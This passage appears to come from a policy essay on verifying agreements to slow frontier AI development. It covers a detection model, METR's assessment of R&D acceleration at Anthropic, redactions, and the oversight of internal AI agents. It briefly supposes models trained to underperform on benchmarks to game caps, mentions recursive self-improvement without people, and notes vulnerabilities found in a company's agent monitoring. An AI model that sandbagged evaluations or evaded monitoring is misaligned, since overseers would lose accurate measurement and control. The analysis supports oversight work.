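There is also disagreement over whether domestic regulation should come before international agreement. Ilya Sutskever, a signatory of the July statement, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally." AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to begin with domestic regulation. A country that has limited its own companies can show others that it is serious and that the limits work, but it loses some of its lead while it waits for them to respond.

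Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, the two countries might not need to trust each other as long as each could quickly tell when the other sped up. Detecting this would be harder than it is between American companies, because neither government is likely to welcome the other's evaluators into its laboratories.

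## Measuring the pace of AI development

Companies or governments that agree to slow AI development need to know whether the others are complying. Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to The Decoder. The difficulty of verifying compliance depends partly on how much each side would lose if the agreement collapsed.

### How much detection an agreement needs

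The opening example of two firms that can test carefully or rush gives a rough answer. In its second form, each firm earns 4 if both take care and 2 if both rush, while a firm that rushes while its rival takes care earns 5. If the firms meet only once, both rush. Suppose instead that they meet repeatedly, and that both take care until someone detects a breach, after which both rush in every round. Profits are too noisy to reveal a breach, so the firms rely on a check that catches one with probability *q* in the round when it happens. Let *δ* be the value to a firm now of a payoff of 1 in the next round.

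A firm that rushes once gains 5 − 4 = 1. If the check catches it, the firm earns 2 instead of 4 in every later round, a loss worth 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) now. It takes care if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ (1 − *δ*)/(2*δ*)

At *δ* = 0.5, the check has to catch at least half of all breaches. At *δ* = 0.8, one in eight is enough, because a patient firm has more to lose. If *δ* is below one third, even perfect detection won't deter a breach. A company that expects the race to be over within months may have a *δ* that low.

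Late detection also weakens the agreement. If the check catches every breach but only after *L* rounds, the firm gains 1 in each of those rounds before it starts to lose 2, and it takes care only if *δ*^*L* ≥ 1/3. With three-month rounds and *δ* = 0.8, a delay of a year is short enough, but 15 months is too long. If development then speeds up so that three months matter as much as six did before, the longest tolerable delay falls to six months.

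False alarms also make the agreement harder to sustain. If the check wrongly reports a breach with probability *f* in a round when both firms are careful, the required *q* rises by 1.5*f*. At *δ* = 0.8, a 10% false alarm rate raises *q* from 0.125 to 0.275, and two careful firms would keep their agreement for only ten rounds on average.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the pace of AI development at a leading company. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees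 and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

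METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. For example, if the scores had risen by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 points a year in the second, the ratio of the second rate to the first would be 1.9.

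| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because the best models now get nearly everything right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later.

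Internal data made a real difference to the result. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and data from newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that a single strong model had caused a jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the date when most employees got access to it, a date nobody outside the company could have known.

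METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. If so, a pace that doubled from 1 to 2 would have risen to only about 1.2 without that help. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

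The measurement covers well-specified tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim goes further than the evidence, since nobody knows how closely benchmark scores track ability in messier work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check METR's reasons because Anthropic removed the details.

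### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

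The public can read METR's conclusions but has to trust its judgement for much of the evidence behind them. Seeing the hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the matter, because much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

The arrangement had other weaknesses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but the company stopped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined it, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed the work. Karpf's worry that evaluators may hope to work for the companies they check is therefore realistic, even though METR handled this case openly. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledges that it could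 lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### The August risk report

METR's access also allowed it to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

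The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI accelerates progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

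No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A company might have to act unless it can show that it is below the threshold, or only once someone has shown that it is above. Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the data and decided what to publish, so it could resolve the doubt in its own favour without saying anything false.

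Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had reached their ceiling by August 2026, which made them less useful for measuring the pace of AI development, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report. The company rated the risk as "low" with less confidence than before.

METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report, from February, more severely. That report relied on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. An outside reviewer can therefore catch weak reasoning even when the conclusion is right. However, this review appeared in May, about three months after the month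 the report covered. If a company were breaking an agreement, three months would be a good part of the tolerable delay in the example.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has proposed a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that its own AI leads. In September, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026. The share had been below 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power.

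The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the level depends on judgements that outsiders can't easily check. A Claude model that rates Claude's work may misjudge it in either direction. The share also depends on how one counts. If a project consists of one decision about what to study and nine routine experiments, and AI leads all the experiments, then it leads 90% of the tasks. But it leads only half of the project if the decision matters as much as the experiments together. Epoch AI, a research group, has proposed a standard list of tasks in AI research, which would at least let companies count the same things.

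Even a correct share would not measure how fast research is moving. If AI did 26% of a fixed workload instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would finish only 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. METR's estimate of a factor of about two could still be right, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and people may choose different projects when some tasks take less effort.

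Counting code can also overstate progress. One example in a discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, is a team that originally spent half its time on coding. If the other half can't be sped up and no code is wasted, faster coding can at most double the team's output. If the amount of code more than doubles, either the other work sped up too or some of the code adds little. One participant described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

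Researchers also disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, interprets this as a gain of about 40-fold and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. A model by the AI Futures Project implies about eightfold. The same employee survey could therefore support either a reassuring or an alarming conclusion, depending on the conversion rate used.

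### What other instruments can detect

Computing power is harder to hide than research. A large data centre takes a long time to build and uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can estimate a company's or a country's capacity before the chips are running. But they can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or running safety tests. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the same chips. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, a company with a fixed number of chips advances as though its supply doubled each year. METR found that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration, so an inspector who tracked only chips would have missed it.

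Comparing companies' best models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how closely others follow the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that in early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. This lag is a poor measure of the pace of development, because it equals the difference in capability divided by the leader's pace. If the leader doubles its pace while staying equally far ahead in capability, the lag halves, and the followers seem to be catching up when both have sped up. The estimates also cover only released models, so the measured lag shrinks if the leader withholds its best one.

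Revenue can be misleading in a similar way. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, combined growth accelerates even if neither company's growth does.

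US states have begun to require reports, mainly about safety practices and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

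None of these laws limits the pace of development or requires companies to report it. A company could double its pace without an incident and still comply. The laws would be more useful for verifying promises about safety practices, since an auditor can compare a published framework with what the company did.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than outsiders can. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with such evaluators. He also proposes a law that would require them elsewhere, along with testing, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people. Using several organisations matters because a second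 team can repeat measurements that the public can't.

Shorter visits can also find specific problems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents in the period up to 21 July 2026, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Someone who works at the company permanently could check the fixes later.

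| Instrument | What it can detect | How soon | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of computing power | Growth in capacity | Often before a data centre opens | Better algorithms and what the chips are for |
| Lag of open-weight models | Whether followers are close | After both sides release models | Unreleased models and the leader's pace |
| AI-led share of research | Changes in who does the work | Within weeks, if companies publish it | Errors in the ratings and the effect on speed |
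| State incident reports | Serious safety failures | 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | Rapid progress without an incident |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Broken safety commitments | Up to a year or more, from 2028 | Changes between audits |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and plans for training | Possibly days or weeks | Whatever the company withholds |

The capability index that METR used needed about a year of data to detect a doubling in the pace of development, and one analysis of those data still gave a factor of only 1.1. In the earlier example, a year is the longest delay that would deter a breach, and it would be too long once development had doubled in speed. An agreement relying on this index alone would therefore be fragile. Embedded evaluators could notice a breach sooner, but every party to the agreement would have to admit them, and so far the detailed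 evidence comes from one company that volunteered.

### The costs of measuring

Most of what is known about automated AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies," according to *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies have a legitimate reason to release little. A finding about which algorithms work may be very valuable to a rival, and publishing it could speed up the race that measurement was meant to slow. But a company can also hide embarrassing evidence by calling it a trade secret, and readers of a redacted report can't tell which reason applies.

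METR has suggested that governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries could receive details that the public doesn't, according to a summary by PulseAugur. METR also warns that a duty to disclose risks may discourage companies from looking for them. Requiring particular tests would reduce this problem, since companies could not skip them to avoid finding risks. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence. This would not need the company's consent, but it might make the next company less willing to give outsiders access.

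Once a measure has consequences, companies have reason to change the number without changing what it measures. If an agreement capped the share of research that AI leads, a company could have an employee formally approve each project and count it as human-led. If it capped benchmark scores, a company could train a model to do badly on the tests or delay testing it. Anthropic expects its measures to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, but a shift alone would not prove that anyone had slowed down. Several measures together are harder to manipulate, especially if evaluators can compare them with records the company needs for its own work, such as training logs.

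Data about progress can also lead rivals to speed up. A company that reads that Anthropic has doubled its pace may hurry, as the race models suggest. Germany's fuel price database similarly informed competing stations as well as drivers. Evaluators therefore have a reason to publish only whether each company has kept to an agreed limit.

Embedded evaluators could not reliably tell whether a company had kept to a limit on the speed of AI development, because METR's range of estimates was so wide. Dates are easier to verify. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR has already used the date when most employees gained access to each model, so an embedded evaluator could check whether the company had waited. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as "much stronger", and a small research team might secretly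 use the model before other employees had access.
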